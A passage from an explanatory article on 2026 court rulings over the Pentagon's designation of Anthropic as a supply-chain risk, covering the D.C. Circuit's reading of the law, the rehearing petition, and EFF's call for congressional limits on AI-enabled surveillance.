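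The law in that case covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority applied the word "manipulate" to the way Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt that the company's motives were good, but they were irrelevant under its reading of the law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words limited the law to hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now use it against any contractor that enforced a restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review adds that the law might now cover even a software company that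 can cut off a customer for not paying.

The two courts also disagreed about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it said in public, and observed that years of advocacy had brought no punishment. The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different measures. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the order that removed Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, which a contract dispute could explain. The measures before Lin included Hegseth's instruction to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, which a contract dispute can't easily explain.

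On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but this ruling doesn't bar the rest of the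 government from using it.

### What the courts left open

Neither court decided whether the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support would be lawful. Lin's finding of retaliation concerned why the government punished the company. If the Pentagon had merely ended the contract and hired a competitor that set no such limits, Anthropic would have had little basis for a lawsuit, but the public would have had just as much reason to worry about surveillance.

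A promise to limit AI to "all lawful uses" protects people no better than the law does. American agencies can already buy many records about people without a warrant, so an agency might keep that promise while using a model to combine those records into a profile of almost everyone. A court might forbid this, but nobody can be sure until someone brings a case, and people can't easily sue over a secret program.

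EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes Lin's ruling but argues that Americans' privacy should not depend on a private negotiation between military officials and an AI company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, wants Congress to set the limits instead. It also notes that Lin did not decide whether a company's restrictions on how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech.

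The dispute supports the EFF's argument in another way. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic because he had other suppliers, so the competition that usually limits companies' power over the public also limited one company's power to refuse the state. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have been more effective, but its unelected executives would also have had some control over military policy. Open models weaken such refusals further, because an agency can run one on its own computers without signing a contract. A law against mass surveillance would bind the agency whichever model it used.
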